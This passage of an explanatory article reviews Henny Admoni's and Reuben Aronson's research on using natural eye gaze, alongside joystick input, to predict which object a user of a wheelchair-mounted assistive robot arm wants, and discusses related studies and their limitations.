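# Henny Admoni's research on eye gaze for predicting user goals in assistive robot arms

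## Joystick-driven robot arms and the problem of knowing what the user wants

Henny Admoni is a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, where she leads the Human And Robot Partners (HARP) Lab. According to KTH's profile *Henny Admoni*, her main interest is how natural human communication, such as gaze, can reveal a person's intentions. Much of her work on this concerns robot arms for people with limited use of their own arms, and she did most of it with Reuben Aronson, who completed a doctorate under her in 2022. They wanted to know whether such an arm could use its user's eye movements to predict which object the user wants.

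These robot arms attach to a powered wheelchair and pick things up for someone who cannot easily do so by hand. One of the best known is the JACO, from the Canadian company Kinova. Kinova's *Robotic arm* page lists spinal muscular atrophy, muscular dystrophy, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, spinal cord injury, cerebral palsy and stroke among the conditions the arm is meant for. Users are often young and have been disabled for most of their lives. Atigossou, Faieta and colleagues (2024), in *Social impact of the JACO wheelchair-mounted robotic arm on users*, interviewed 21 users in Quebec, aged 17 to 54. Seven had spinal muscular atrophy, four had Duchenne muscular dystrophy, four had cerebral palsy and four had a spinal cord injury. On average, they had used a powered wheelchair for about 23 years and the arm for four.

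The arm's effect on their lives varied. Some users and caregivers felt safer about leaving the user alone, or found that the caregiver had less to do. Others noticed no change, and some found the arm's bulk on the wheelchair a nuisance. Eighteen of the 21 still had paid caregivers. The researchers recruited participants through Kinova and concede that they may have missed people who had stopped using the arm.

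Much of the difficulty of using a robot arm comes from controlling it with a joystick. To close a gripper around a cup, the user has to control six axes, three for the gripper's position and three for its angle, but an ordinary joystick has only two. *Control Input and Natural Gaze for Goal Prediction in Shared Control* (Aronson, 2022) describes the usual solution, modal control. In the first mode, the joystick moves the end-effector (the working end of the arm, such as a gripper or a held fork) along x and y, the two horizontal directions. Pressing a button switches the joystick to z, or height, and yaw, which turns the end-effector left or right. Another press switches it to pitch and roll, which tip and twist the end-effector. A person reaching for a cup by hand moves up, forward and around in one sweep, but modal control breaks the same reach into separate movements with button presses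 in between.

The JACO's own joystick is a little better because it also twists, which gives it a third axis, but it still needs separate modes for moving the hand, turning the wrist and working the fingers. For *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (2016), Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa interviewed three people who used a JACO at home every day. All three had difficulty changing modes. Simple tasks such as eating took so many movements that the users often gave up and left the tasks to a caregiver, and remembering which mode the arm was in took concentration.

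The same researchers then timed six able-bodied people as they used another Kinova arm to dial 911, pour water from a pitcher and unscrew the lid of a jar. Changing modes took up 17.4 percent of the time. The group was small, but the share was similar for each person and each task. After half an hour and more than a hundred switches on average, the participants were no quicker at switching modes than when they began.

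### Shared autonomy

The robot could fetch an object the user names, but Herlant and colleagues note that users are often less satisfied when a system takes that much control from them. Shared autonomy is a compromise in which the user keeps driving while the robot predicts the user's goal and adds its own motion to the user's command. To make this prediction, the robot has to estimate a probability for each object the user might want, without stopping to ask.

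Admoni's lab builds on a version of shared autonomy that Shervin Javdani developed with Admoni and other colleagues, and that Aronson's thesis restates. The robot starts with a fixed list of possible goals. It can't directly observe which one the user has in mind, so it treats each joystick command as evidence about the user's goal. This requires predicting how people with different goals would steer, and the predictions come from a quantity called Q.

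Q_g(u) is a score for the command u on the supposition that the user wants goal g. It measures how well things will go if the user gives that command now and then finishes the reach in the best possible way. A push toward the cup scores well because little work remains afterward. A push away from it scores badly, since somebody will have to undo it. The score also depends on where the arm is at the time, though the formulas below leave that out for brevity. The model then assumes that people choose commands like this:

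p(u | g) ∝ exp(Q_g(u))

The probability that a user with goal g gives command u grows exponentially with the command's score. The user is about 2.7 times as likely to choose a command that scores one point higher than another, and about 20 times as likely to choose one that scores three points higher. So the user in this model mostly steers sensibly, making small mistakes fairly often and large ones rarely.

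Each time a command arrives, the robot revises its probabilities with Bayes' rule:

new p(g) = p(u | g) × old p(g) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all the goals)

Suppose two cups are on a table, one to the left and one to the right, and each has a 0.5 probability of being the one the user wants. The user pushes the joystick forward. Both cups are ahead of the gripper, so the push is equally likely whichever cup the user wants, and the left cup's probability stays at 0.5. Next the user pushes left. If the probability of this push is 0.6 for a person who wants the left cup and 0.2 for a person who wants the right cup, the left cup's probability becomes 0.6 × 0.5 divided by (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), which is 0.75. A second push to the left, with the same likelihoods, raises it to 0.9.

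The robot does not wait for certainty before it helps. For every action a that it could take, it works out the action's score for each goal, weights the scores by the current probabilities and adds them up. Then it picks the action with the highest total:

the action a that maximizes Σ_g p(g) Q_g(a)

With invented scores for the cup example, moving straight ahead scores −4 whichever cup the user wants. Moving diagonally to the left scores −3 if the user wants the left cup and −6 if the user wants the right one. When each cup has a probability of 0.5, the diagonal move averages −4.5, so the robot moves straight ahead, which is useful for either cup. After the user's first push to the left, the diagonal move averages −3.75 and becomes the better choice. The robot adds its chosen action to the user's current command, and the arm carries out the sum.

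An ideal planner would take into account that it will learn more about the goal later, and might even move in a way that draws out a revealing command. Computing such a plan takes far too long in practice, so Javdani and colleagues used a shortcut called hindsight optimization, in which the robot chooses each action as if all doubt about the goal would disappear at the next step. This makes the calculation manageable, but it also means the robot never moves just to gain information.

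The model also treats successive commands as independent once the goal is fixed, which is a strong assumption. Someone who holds the joystick to the left for a second produces a run of nearly identical readings, and Bayes' rule as written above counts each one as new evidence. The model can identify the user's real goal only if that goal is on the list from the start.

### Gaze as a second source of evidence

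In the example, the robot learned nothing until the user pushed sideways, and with modal control that push can come late. The user's gaze may reveal the goal sooner. Psychologists have studied for decades where people look while they work with their hands, and they have found a consistent pattern. In a 2001 experiment that Aronson describes, Roland Johansson and colleagues had people pick up an object, carry it around an obstacle and set it down somewhere else. The participants looked at the object until just before they grasped it, at the obstacle until just before they steered around it, and at the destination just before they put the object down. They rarely looked at their hands. Other researchers found similar patterns in people making tea or sandwiches.

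According to Belardinelli's review *Gaze-based intention estimation*, the eyes lead the hand by half a second to a second. People doing manual tasks look mostly at things that matter to the task, often right before they need them. Gaze can therefore indicate the next step before the hand begins it.

Controlling a robot arm with a joystick, however, differs from using one's own hands. Aronson cites an experiment in which people learned to steer a cursor with an unfamiliar, unintuitive controller. Beginners kept their eyes on the cursor and only glanced at the target, but once they had mastered the controls, they looked around much as people do when using their hands. Most participants in robot studies are beginners, and they too spend much of their time watching the robot arm.

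Admoni and Srinivasa (2016), in *Predicting user intent through eye gaze for shared autonomy*, proposed adding gaze to the model that already handled the joystick. Admoni was then a postdoctoral fellow in Siddhartha Srinivasa's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon. The mathematics changes little. The goal is still hidden and the robot still chooses its action by hindsight optimization, but the model now treats both gaze and joystick commands as observations that update the probability of each goal. Aronson summarizes the idea as judging the goal by how close the user's gaze falls to each candidate.

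In the two-cup example, suppose a user who wants the left cup is four times as likely to look at it as a user who wants the right cup. A single look at the left cup during the forward push would then raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.8, before the user had made any sideways movement. The size of this gain depends on the assumed ratio. If people often look at the cup they don't want, or never look at either, the gain shrinks or disappears, and only recordings of people operating a robot can show how often that happens. Admoni and Srinivasa's paper included only a pilot implementation, which used a head-mounted eye tracker to collect gaze data.

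### Natural and deliberate gaze

The proposal concerned natural gaze, which is where people look spontaneously while doing a task. Most earlier robot systems with eye trackers had relied on deliberate gaze, in which the user looks at an object to command the robot to fetch it. Natural gaze requires no extra effort from the user, but the user won't necessarily look at the goal at any particular time, or at all. Deliberate gaze gives the robot better grounds for acting because the user intends the look as a signal. But people also need their eyes for seeing, so a robot that treats every look as a command will respond to idle glances as well, which researchers call the Midas Touch problem. The usual remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period for which the user must keep looking before the system responds.

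A German group has recently developed two systems that use deliberate gaze to control assistive arms. In *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2026), Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and Van Laerhoven put small pictograms on everyday objects, such as a "Drink" symbol on a cup. The user, wearing eye-tracking glasses, looks at a pictogram to choose both the object and the task. Software then has to find the same object in the image from a second camera, which would be mounted on the robot in a finished system.

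The tests measured whether the right selection reached the robot's side of the software. The only participant was a member of the research team, and no robot moved. The right selection arrived 97.1 percent of the time when every object was correctly labeled and 57.8 percent of the time when the researchers deliberately mismatched the labels. In the remaining mismatched cases, the software sent nothing, which is a safe way to fail. When the user faced away from the scene in front of the robot's camera, the software should have sent nothing, but it sent a selection in 45 of 95 attempts.

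In the group's other, larger study, *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2026) let 24 people without motor impairments believe that a Kinova arm was responding to their gaze. In fact, an experimenter sat behind them, watched the eye tracker's video and started preprogrammed movements by hand. The researchers calculated from the recordings that a real system with a half-second dwell time would have caught about 70 percent of the selections. Gaze stayed on the cup for more than half a second in 92 percent of selections, but on a piece of food close to the participant in only 38 percent, partly because people looked down at it without lowering their heads and the tracker is less accurate toward the edge of its view. Participants had also been told to look only at the object they were choosing, which people at home will not always do.

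People with severe motor disabilities took part only through an online survey that included a video of the system. Of its 34 respondents, 14 had such a disability, and the rest were relatives and medical professionals. Seventeen thought they, or the person they cared for, could use the system, three disagreed, and the others did not answer. Only one respondent had ever used a robot arm, which they controlled with a chin switch. This is less surprising because the arms are rare. Two manufacturers told the researchers they had sold about 1,200 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

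Two of the people who sat in front of the actual robot were unsure whether the arm would stop if they looked away while it was working. Nobody had mentioned this worry in the survey.

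## Where people look while operating a robot arm: the 2018 eating study

Admoni and Srinivasa's proposal assumed that people look at what they want while they drive a robot arm. In *Eye-Hand Behavior in Human-Robot Shared Manipulation* (2018), Aronson, Santini and colleagues examined where people actually look, using recordings of an eating task. The recordings came from an experiment that Javdani, Admoni and colleagues describe in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017). The experiment mainly compared four ways of controlling the arm, and participants wore eye trackers throughout.

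Each participant sat in front of a Kinova MICO arm holding a fork and a plate with three morsels, either marshmallows or cake. They said which morsel they wanted, moved the fork above it with a two-axis joystick under modal control, and pressed a button. The robot then lowered the fork, speared the food and served it. After about five minutes of practice, everyone did five trials in each of four conditions. Each trial took between 30 seconds and six minutes.

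In the teleoperation condition the robot gave no help. In full autonomy it picked a morsel at random and speared it while the participant watched. In shared autonomy it helped from the start. In the fourth condition, blending, the robot's help depended on its confidence, which rose as the fork came closer to a morsel. Beyond a set distance its confidence was zero, so the participant was in effect teleoperating.

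The researchers recruited 24 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59 and excluded one who had not followed directions.

### Turning recordings into glances

The eye tracker was a glasses-like frame with an infrared camera pointed at one eye and a second camera facing the scene. At the start of the session, the wearer looked at a series of known points, which the software used to map pupil position to a place in the scene. The estimate is good only near those points, and it gets worse if the frame slips.

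Much of the data was too poor to use. Aronson and colleagues discarded every gaze reading in which the software had less than 60 percent confidence. They then drew a rectangle around the calibration points, enlarged it by 25 percent in each direction, and kept a trial only if at least 80 percent of its gaze points fell inside. That left 155 trials (36 percent of the original trials) from 16 people, or 95 minutes of data. The filter would also remove a trial in which the tracker worked well but the person spent a lot of time looking outside the rectangle.

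Software then separated the fixations from the saccades, but it could not identify what a person was looking at. Labeling every fixation by hand would have taken a great deal of work, so the researchers labeled only fixations on the morsel the participant was trying to reach, and only in the teleoperation and shared autonomy conditions. They counted a fixation only if the eyes clearly jumped toward the morsel before it and clearly jumped away afterward. A program suggested candidates, and a person checked each one against the video. A second person labeled a random tenth of the data, and the two agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is complete agreement).

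When the fork is just above the food, the eyes hardly move between the two. The researchers left out unclear cases of this kind, so people may have looked at the food more often than the researchers counted.

### Planning and monitoring glances

The paper describes one teleoperated trial from beginning to end. The participant looked at the morsel after about one second, before touching the joystick, then spent five seconds moving the fork horizontally to roughly the right position without looking at the morsel again. From the seventh second they lowered the fork toward the plate, looking back and forth between fork and morsel, presumably to judge the distance. From 12 to 24 seconds they rotated the fork and looked only at parts of the robot. They then spent about nine seconds fine-tuning the fork's horizontal position, looking repeatedly at the morsel, and made a few last adjustments too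 small for the software to classify. They pressed the button at 41 seconds.

Aronson and colleagues distinguish planning glances at the target, which happen while the joystick is idle, from monitoring glances, which happen while it is in use. The first glance in this sequence is a planning glance.

In 76 percent of trials, the participant made a planning glance before the first movement, much as people do when they reach by hand. These glances are useful for predicting the goal because they come before there is any joystick input. But the coders found no such glance in the other 24 percent of trials.

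Planning glances were also much rarer after the start. The researchers checked the one-second window before each joystick movement and found a planning glance in 14 percent of the windows under teleoperation and 13 percent under shared autonomy. The definitions may partly explain this. Two joystick movements counted as separate if more than a tenth of a second passed between them, so the window before one movement could overlap with the previous movement, and a look at the morsel during that overlap would count as monitoring. Still, a robot could not expect a new planning glance before each joystick movement.

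How often people made monitoring glances depended on how they were using the joystick. Under teleoperation, they looked at the morsel more often while moving the fork along y, one of the two horizontal directions, than while rotating it in any way. They also looked more often while moving it along x, the other horizontal direction, than while turning it left or right. Repeated monitoring, meaning two or more glances during one spell in a mode, was more common in the x-y mode than in the pitch-roll mode, though it happened in fewer than half of the spells in any mode. One likely reason is that a person has to see the morsel to line the fork up with it, but can judge the fork's angle by looking at the fork. In shared autonomy, the robot did most of the lifting and rotating, so people used the joystick too little outside the x-y mode to allow the same comparison.

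The late monitoring glances are probably less useful for predicting the goal than the early planning ones, because by the time someone is making fine adjustments above a marshmallow, the fork's position is already a strong clue to which marshmallow they want.

In the thesis, Aronson reports that 68 percent of fixations in the eating task were on the end-effector or the fork. People can feel where their own hand is without looking, but they have to watch a robot's. Some participants completed a trial without ever looking at the morsel they were after, especially after repeating the task a few times with the same plate.

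### Joystick commands, pupils and scan patterns

The joystick could move the fork diagonally, but people nearly always pushed it almost exactly forward, back, left or right. As in the earlier two-cup example, a push straight ahead may reveal nothing about the goal. Participants' commands were mostly along the two horizontal axes under shared autonomy, but were spread more evenly over all six axes under teleoperation.

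The researchers also measured pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort. Participants' pupils were larger when they were using the joystick than when they weren't. The difference was statistically significant, but the test's degrees of freedom imply that only nine people had enough usable data to be included. The paper also reports that pupils were about 2.5 percent larger during joystick use than in the fully autonomous trials, which is similar to the change earlier research had found under mental load.

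Pupil size may have changed for reasons other than mental effort. The tracker measured pupils in pixels, so a pupil could appear to change size when the eye turned. People may also have blinked more when they weren't steering, and a half-closed eyelid hides part of the pupil. Aronson and colleagues raise both possibilities and call for an experiment with stricter control of lighting and blinking.

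Their last analysis used only the path of the gaze, not what people were looking at. They cut the recordings into one-second pieces, grouped similar paths, and found the three patterns, out of 200, that best separated teleoperation from full autonomy. A simple classifier that counted these patterns distinguished the two conditions with 83 percent accuracy. The patterns seemed to be jumps between the table and something higher up, probably the robot arm, while the person was aiming.

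The paper presents this as evidence that gaze reveals a lot about an operator's intentions, which is a generous reading. The classifier distinguished people controlling the robot from people watching it, and a robot already has that information. The researchers had also grouped the paths from all participants together and adjusted the grouping by hand, so the test data were not entirely new to the system.

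### What the study left open

Aronson and colleagues described participants' behavior but did not try to predict which morsel a participant wanted, or measure whether gaze revealed the goal sooner than the joystick did. They also did not count glances at the other two morsels, so the study provides only half of the comparison needed for the two-cup example in the previous section. That example depended on how much more often people look at the cup they want than at the one they don't.

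The researchers considered poor data quality their biggest problem with gaze. The tracker followed only one eye, its camera could not be adjusted to fit the wearer, and they had calibrated it only once per person. They later had better results with an adjustable tracker that followed both eyes. Another difficulty is that eye trackers record only the center of a person's gaze, so they can't show when someone keeps track of a marshmallow out of the corner of their eye or remembers where it is.

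The participants were also beginners. The researchers expected gaze to change with practice, as it did in the cursor experiment, and wanted to bring people back for repeated sessions. Someone who has used an arm at home for four years may look in quite different places from someone with five minutes' practice. Aronson adds that people with disabilities may also have different gaze patterns from the able-bodied volunteers in the lab's experiments.

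### Gaze as a sign of trouble

While studying how people look at their goals, Aronson and Admoni noticed that people also look at problems. Their examples came from a separate, later set of recordings, described in *HARMONIC* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2018). These recordings were of the same eating task, also with 24 participants, but were made with a better eye tracker.

*Gaze for Error Detection During Human-Robot Shared Manipulation*, a 2018 workshop paper by Aronson and Admoni, describes two kinds of problems. In one, the user wanted to lower the fork but the robot's elbow was in the way. This is hard to fix with a joystick that moves only the end-effector, because the rest of the arm, not the fork, is in the wrong place. People then looked at the joint causing the problem, although they almost never looked at any part of the robot except the end-effector when things were going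 well. In the other, the arm blocked the user's view of the food. People had kept their heads very steady until then, but now moved them left or right to see around the arm.

Each of these happened at least five times in the 480 recorded trials. Other surprises happened only once, and Aronson and Admoni used these to argue that nobody can list every failure in advance and collect enough examples of each to train a detector. They suggested that a robot should learn what normal gaze looks like and treat any large departure from it as a warning. In the simplest version, the robot would keep a list of things people normally look at during the task, here the end-effector and the target, and detect when the user looked at something else.

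The robot's response would depend on how well it could identify the problem. If the user was staring at the arm's badly placed elbow, the robot could briefly take control, rearrange its joints while keeping the fork in place, and hand control back. If it couldn't identify the problem, it could stop assisting and leave the user in full control.

Deciding what counts as normal is difficult. In the 41-second trial, for instance, the participant spent 12 seconds looking at different parts of the robot while rotating the fork, possibly to check that the arm wouldn't collide with itself. A strict detector might interrupt a user who was only being careful.

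The workshop paper did not include a working detector. In *Eye Gaze for Assistive Manipulation* (2020), Aronson and Admoni mentioned preliminary work in which learning methods could predict failures from gaze, but they gave no figures. They also proposed an experiment in which the robot would stay farther from an obstacle if the user kept glancing at it, on the theory that these glances show worry. In his 2022 thesis, Aronson still listed detecting such problems as future work.

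Another group, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2025), has since tested the general idea in *Gazing at Failure*. They had 27 people take turns with a robot placing the pieces of a tangram puzzle. They made the robot fail once per puzzle, either by freezing for 15 seconds with a piece in its gripper or by putting a piece in the wrong place. People shifted their gaze more often during both kinds of failure. Some of that increase is unsurprising, because the researchers counted shifts over the robot's whole turn and a failure made the turn at least 15 seconds longer. But when the robot froze, people also spent a larger share of the time looking at its face and body, which a longer turn doesn't explain.

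In *Real-Time Detection of Robot Failures Using Gaze Dynamics in Collaborative Tasks* (2025), the same researchers trained classifiers on data from 26 participants. Given the first five seconds of a failure, the classifiers distinguished a freeze from normal operation with about 90 percent accuracy, and a misplaced piece with about 80 percent. For these tests, the researchers supplied the start time of each failure, which a real robot would not have. When the classifiers monitored gaze continuously, the best accuracy fell to about 60 percent, and the classifier that caught the most failures was right less than half the time. The participants only had to watch while the robot took its turn. A person driving an arm with a joystick already uses their eyes to steer, which could make signs of a failure harder to detect.

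## Predicting the goal from recorded gaze: the 2019 to 2021 work

To test whether gaze could identify a user's goal, the lab needed recordings in which it already knew the goal. The lab had these in HARMONIC, its public data set of the eating task, because the 24 participants had said beforehand which of the three marshmallows they wanted. Newman and colleagues recruited only people new to the task, and each person did five trials at each of four levels of assistance.

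The arm's movement was a weighted average of the user's command and the robot's, with the robot's share set to zero, one-third, two-thirds or all. Even at zero, the robot kept calculating which marshmallow the joystick commands pointed to, so the researchers could compare predictions from gaze and from the joystick on the same unassisted trials.

An eye tracker produces only a stream of points in the video from the wearer's head-mounted camera. Software has to group these points into fixations, identify the object each fixation was on, and infer the goal from the sequence of objects.

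The lab's software used speed to divide the gaze recording into fixations, because the eyes move much faster in a saccade than in a fixation. It sorted the readings into a slow group and a fast group, then joined consecutive slow readings into one fixation. On recordings that other researchers had labeled by hand, it found 92 percent of the saccade readings, but more than a quarter of the readings it classed as saccades were something else. As a result, it sometimes split one fixation in two, which does less harm than merging looks at two different objects.

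### Working out what the user is looking at

In *Semantic Gaze Labeling for Human-Robot Shared Manipulation*, Aronson and Admoni (2019) dealt with the second step. The system already has the positions of the robot's joints and the marshmallows. Software uses printed markers in the workspace to locate the head-mounted camera, and can then calculate where each object appears in the video.

The obvious method is to choose the object nearest to the gaze point. This works when the tracker is accurate, but a poor calibration or a slipped frame shifts all the gaze points in the same direction. Suppose the fork is straight ahead, marshmallow A is 10 degrees to the right, marshmallow B is 16 degrees to the right, and the tracker reads 4 degrees too far to the right. When the user looks at the fork and then at A, the tracker records gaze points at 4 and 14 degrees. The first is still closest to the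 fork, but the second is 4 degrees from A and only 2 from B, so the software chooses B.

Aronson and Admoni solved this by comparing movements as well as positions. In the example, the gaze point moved 10 degrees between the two looks. A is 10 degrees from the fork and B is 16, so A is the better match. Both readings contain the same 4-degree error, so it disappears when the software subtracts one from the other. Real errors drift, but more slowly than the eyes move, so most of the error still cancels.

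The comparison works only if the software has labeled the previous fixation correctly. If it had labeled the look at the fork as a look at A, a further 10 degrees to the right would have pointed to B, and that wrong label would have distorted the next comparison too.

The researchers tested the method on 3,861 hand-labeled fixations. Choosing the nearest object gave the right label 65.9 percent of the time, and adding the movement comparison raised this to 75.8 percent, the paper's main result. However, the classifier was always given the true label of the previous fixation, which a working robot would not have. When it had to rely on its own previous label, it scored 65.5 percent, no better than the nearest-object method. It beat that method only when the gaze point was more than about 7 degrees from the object.

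The test was also easier than goal prediction, because it treated the three marshmallows as a single category. Even the human labels were uncertain. Four people labeled the same 12 trials with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.645, compared with 0.94 in the 2018 study, where coders only had to recognize looks at the target.

### Counting looks and modeling sequences

The third step was *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation*, by Aronson, Almutlak and Admoni in 2021. They used hand-assigned labels for what the user was looking at, so their results show how well gaze can predict a goal once that is known. They kept only unassisted trials in which the participant succeeded, which left 64 of 120. The trials they dropped may include some in which the user most needed help.

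Only 16 percent of the fixations in HARMONIC were on a marshmallow, and six of the 64 trials had no marshmallow fixations.

One way to predict the goal is to use only the number of looks at each marshmallow, ignoring their order and length. In the version the researchers tested, each extra look multiplies a marshmallow's score by about 2.7. If someone looks three times at the left marshmallow, once at the middle one and never at the right one, the predicted probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

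The alternative was a hidden Markov model, a standard tool for describing sequences. It represents the person as being in one of several states at each step, none of which can be observed directly, and the researchers used three. Each state has its own probabilities for what the person looks at, such as the fork or the left marshmallow, and for which state comes next. The states have no assigned meaning, and the software finds the probabilities that best fit the training sequences.

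This kind of model doesn't track time, so the researchers represented the length of each fixation by repeating its label once for every full 250 milliseconds, with a minimum of one and a maximum of three. An 800-millisecond fixation on the fork counts three times, and so does a five-second one. The maximum keeps a few long fixations from outweighing everything else.

They trained one model for each marshmallow, using only trials in which the participant wanted that marshmallow. For a new trial, they calculated how likely each model was to produce the observed sequence. If the three likelihoods are 6, 3 and 1 in a million, the marshmallows' probabilities of being the goal are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This is Bayes' rule with all three goals equally likely at the start.

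The paper follows one trial in which the participant wanted marshmallow 2, the last of three numbered from 0. The participant looked mainly at the fork, especially early on, but looked at marshmallow 0 about halfway through the trial and at marshmallow 1 about 65 percent of the way through. Counting failed to identify the goal. The model for marshmallow 2, however, had learned a pattern in which people who want it sometimes look at the others. One of its hidden states allowed for occasional looks at marshmallow 0, and another for looks at marshmallow 1. After the looks at marshmallow 1, the sequence method predicted the right goal for the rest of the trial.

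### Results on 64 trials

Guessing would identify the right marshmallow a third of the time. All three methods did better:

| Method | Correct at the end of the trial | Median probability for the right marshmallow | Median point at which a correct prediction settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | 67.1% (43 trials) | 0.991 | 8.6% of the trial (31 trials) |
| Counting looks | 57.8% (37 trials) | 0.827 | 32% of the trial (37 trials) |
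| Joystick | 53.1% (34 trials) | 0.478 | 45% of the trial (9 trials) |

The sequence model's lead over counting is fragile. In the main test, trials from the same person could appear in both the training and test data. When Aronson and colleagues tested the model only on people it had not been trained on, it predicted the goal correctly in 38 trials (59.4 percent), one more than counting, which needs no training.

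The scoring also put counting at a disadvantage by treating ties as mistakes. Counting produces a tie whenever the user looks at none of the marshmallows, which happened in six trials. Random guesses in those trials would have been right about twice on average, raising counting's score to 39.

The sequence model's probabilities were often close to zero or one because small differences multiply over a long sequence. The average trial had 60 fixations, and if each one is 1.1 times as likely under one model as under another, the whole sequence is about 300 times as likely. The sequence model gave the right marshmallow a median probability of 0.991 but a mean of only 0.643, because when it was wrong it often gave the right marshmallow a probability close to zero. Counting had almost the same mean, 0.637. When the user never looked at a marshmallow, counting left all three at one-third, while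 the sequence model still made a prediction and did badly.

The joystick method's 53.1 percent is surprisingly low for the end of a successful trial, when the fork is above the chosen marshmallow. A rule that picked the marshmallow nearest to the fork would almost always have been right. The joystick method scored each command by how well it served each goal, and it did not update while the joystick was idle, regardless of where the fork was. Beating it then is therefore a modest achievement. Gaze would be more useful if it revealed the goal earlier.

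To measure this, the researchers took the trials that ended with a correct prediction and found when the prediction stopped changing. In a 40-second trial, the medians would be about 3 seconds for the sequence model, 13 for counting and 18 for the joystick. This order makes sense because participants spent much of the first half turning the fork into position, which takes similar commands for any marshmallow, but they could look at the one they wanted from the start.

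The joystick figure is weak, though, because it rests on only nine trials. The researchers left out trials in which a method's starting guess, made before it had any data, happened to be right, and this removed 25 of the joystick's 34 correct trials. The measure also depends on hindsight, since a robot three seconds into a trial can't tell whether its current prediction will last.

### The case for combining gaze and joystick

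Using both gaze and joystick predictions helps mainly when they fail in different trials, because one can then make up for the other. The researchers found no correlation between the trials where the sequence model was right and those where the joystick prediction was right (p = 0.854).

If the two methods' errors were independent, both would fail in about 15 percent of trials, and at least one would be right in the other 85 percent. A robot combining them could reach 85 percent accuracy only if it always chose the correct prediction when the two conflicted. A sample of 64 trials could be too small to detect a moderate correlation between the errors.

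The sequence model's extreme probabilities are also a problem, because a wrong gaze prediction can override a correct joystick prediction. If the model gives the right marshmallow a probability of 0.01 and a wrong one 0.98, while the joystick gives them 0.8 and 0.1, then multiplying the two sources, as Bayes' rule does for independent evidence, produces 0.008 for the right marshmallow and 0.098 for the wrong one. Aronson and colleagues proposed treating gaze as a "signal of opportunity", using it when it is informative and otherwise relying on the joystick. They also warned that people look at things they want to avoid as well as things they want to reach, a complication the marshmallow task did not include. They left a test with a live robot to a later experiment.

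### Results from other groups

Another group, Razin and Feigh, had already compared gaze with movement in *Learning to Predict Intent from Gaze During Robotic Hand-Eye Coordination* (2017). They had seven people operate an arcade claw machine with levers, and analyzed 63 of the trials. The claw's movements alone predicted the user's intention with 89 percent accuracy on average, and the eye data alone with about 80 percent. Adding gaze to the claw data did not significantly improve the predictions, even when the researchers shifted the two in time to allow for the eyes moving first.

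In this study, however, the software had to predict whether the user was moving the claw, about to move it or holding it still, while Aronson's had to predict which object the user wanted. Razin and Feigh also defined these intentions by the claw's movement, which gave the claw data an advantage. Because 77 percent of the samples were "move", always answering "move" would have scored nearly as well as the eye data did.

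Razin and Feigh suggest two reasons for the result. In 58 percent of the samples, the participants' eyes were following something moving, which is little help in predicting what comes next. The participants were also beginners, who may have watched the claw, or their own hands on the levers, more than experts would.

Anna Belardinelli's work at the Honda Research Institute Europe is more encouraging. Fuchs and Belardinelli (2021), in *Gaze-Based Intention Estimation for Shared Autonomy in Pick-and-Place Tasks*, also applied hidden Markov models to natural gaze. Participants moved their own arm to control a simulated gripper, picking up one of three cylinders and putting it down in one of three places. The models' predictions were right 78 percent of the time with the cylinders in a row and 75 percent with them in a triangle. A simpler design, with one model for picking up any cylinder and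 another for putting it down anywhere, reached 88 and 90 percent.

Much of this accuracy came from the position of the button that closed the gripper, which showed whether the user was picking something up or putting it down and so cut the possible answers from six to three. Without the button, accuracy fell to between 51 and 59 percent, compared with about 17 percent for guessing. The pandemic limited the study to four participants, including both authors.

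The study gives some support to using whole sequences of gaze. Fuchs and Belardinelli compared their models with a rule that waited until the user had looked at one object for half a second. That rule was right 62 to 66 percent of the time, slightly better than the models without the button, but it produced a prediction only about half the time, while the models produced one almost continuously. When the rule waited for two seconds, as some deliberate-gaze systems do, it was less accurate and produced predictions much less often.

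Belardinelli and other colleagues then moved to virtual reality in a 2022 study, which she describes in Robohub's *Estimating manipulation intentions to ease teleoperation* (2022). People used two grippers on a cluttered table, and the software had to choose among 12 possible actions. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false detections, was above 80 percent. Adding hand movement to the gaze and grasp-button data barely helped, because people usually looked at the target before their hand's path revealed it.

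This is nearly the reverse of Razin and Feigh's result. The two studies predicted different things and also used different controls. Belardinelli's participants moved their own arms, so their gaze may have been closer to that of someone reaching by hand. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) supports this explanation. People who moved an object by hand looked mainly at where it was going, but when they steered a robot through a second, linked device, they often looked at the end-effector instead.

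Since then, researchers have built natural gaze into more capable systems. In *MIRAGE*, Sun, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to estimate where a person in virtual reality wanted a robot to grasp. The network used gaze, the robot's movement, a camera image and the positions of the objects. When the researchers tested the contribution of each input, gaze mattered most. In an experiment with 16 people, the network's help significantly increased the rate of successful grasps. It helped only with the grasp, after the user had brought the robot close, so the experiment did not test whether gaze reveals the goal early.

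*GazeAct* (2026), which compares its newer data set with HARMONIC, uses recorded gaze for a different purpose, to train robots that then work without any gaze data.

The closest recent counterpart to the lab's proposal is *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), by Genua, Tabasso and colleagues at Amazon. In their study, 20 people used a game controller to pick items out of a bin with a robot while an eye tracker followed their gaze on a screen. The software uses Bayes' rule to combine gaze and movement and choose among six possible goals, and it gives the robot more control as one goal becomes more likely. On average, it reached 90 percent confidence in a target after 2.6 seconds. Participants took 4.4 seconds per item with this system, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds under two other forms of assistance.

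Gaze may not explain that difference. The 11.2-second method already had the user's intended item as its goal, and was slower because it gave no help until the arm was close. The new system may therefore be faster because it helps earlier, which good predictions from movement alone might also allow. Genua and colleagues left the comparison between predictions with and without gaze to future work.

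## Letting the robot act on gaze: the 2022 cup-grasping experiment

The HARMONIC recordings suggested that gaze could reveal a user's goal before the joystick did, but an earlier prediction is useful only if it changes what the robot does. In *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, Aronson and Admoni (2022) worked out when it would change the robot's behavior, then built a robot that acted on its user's gaze during the task.

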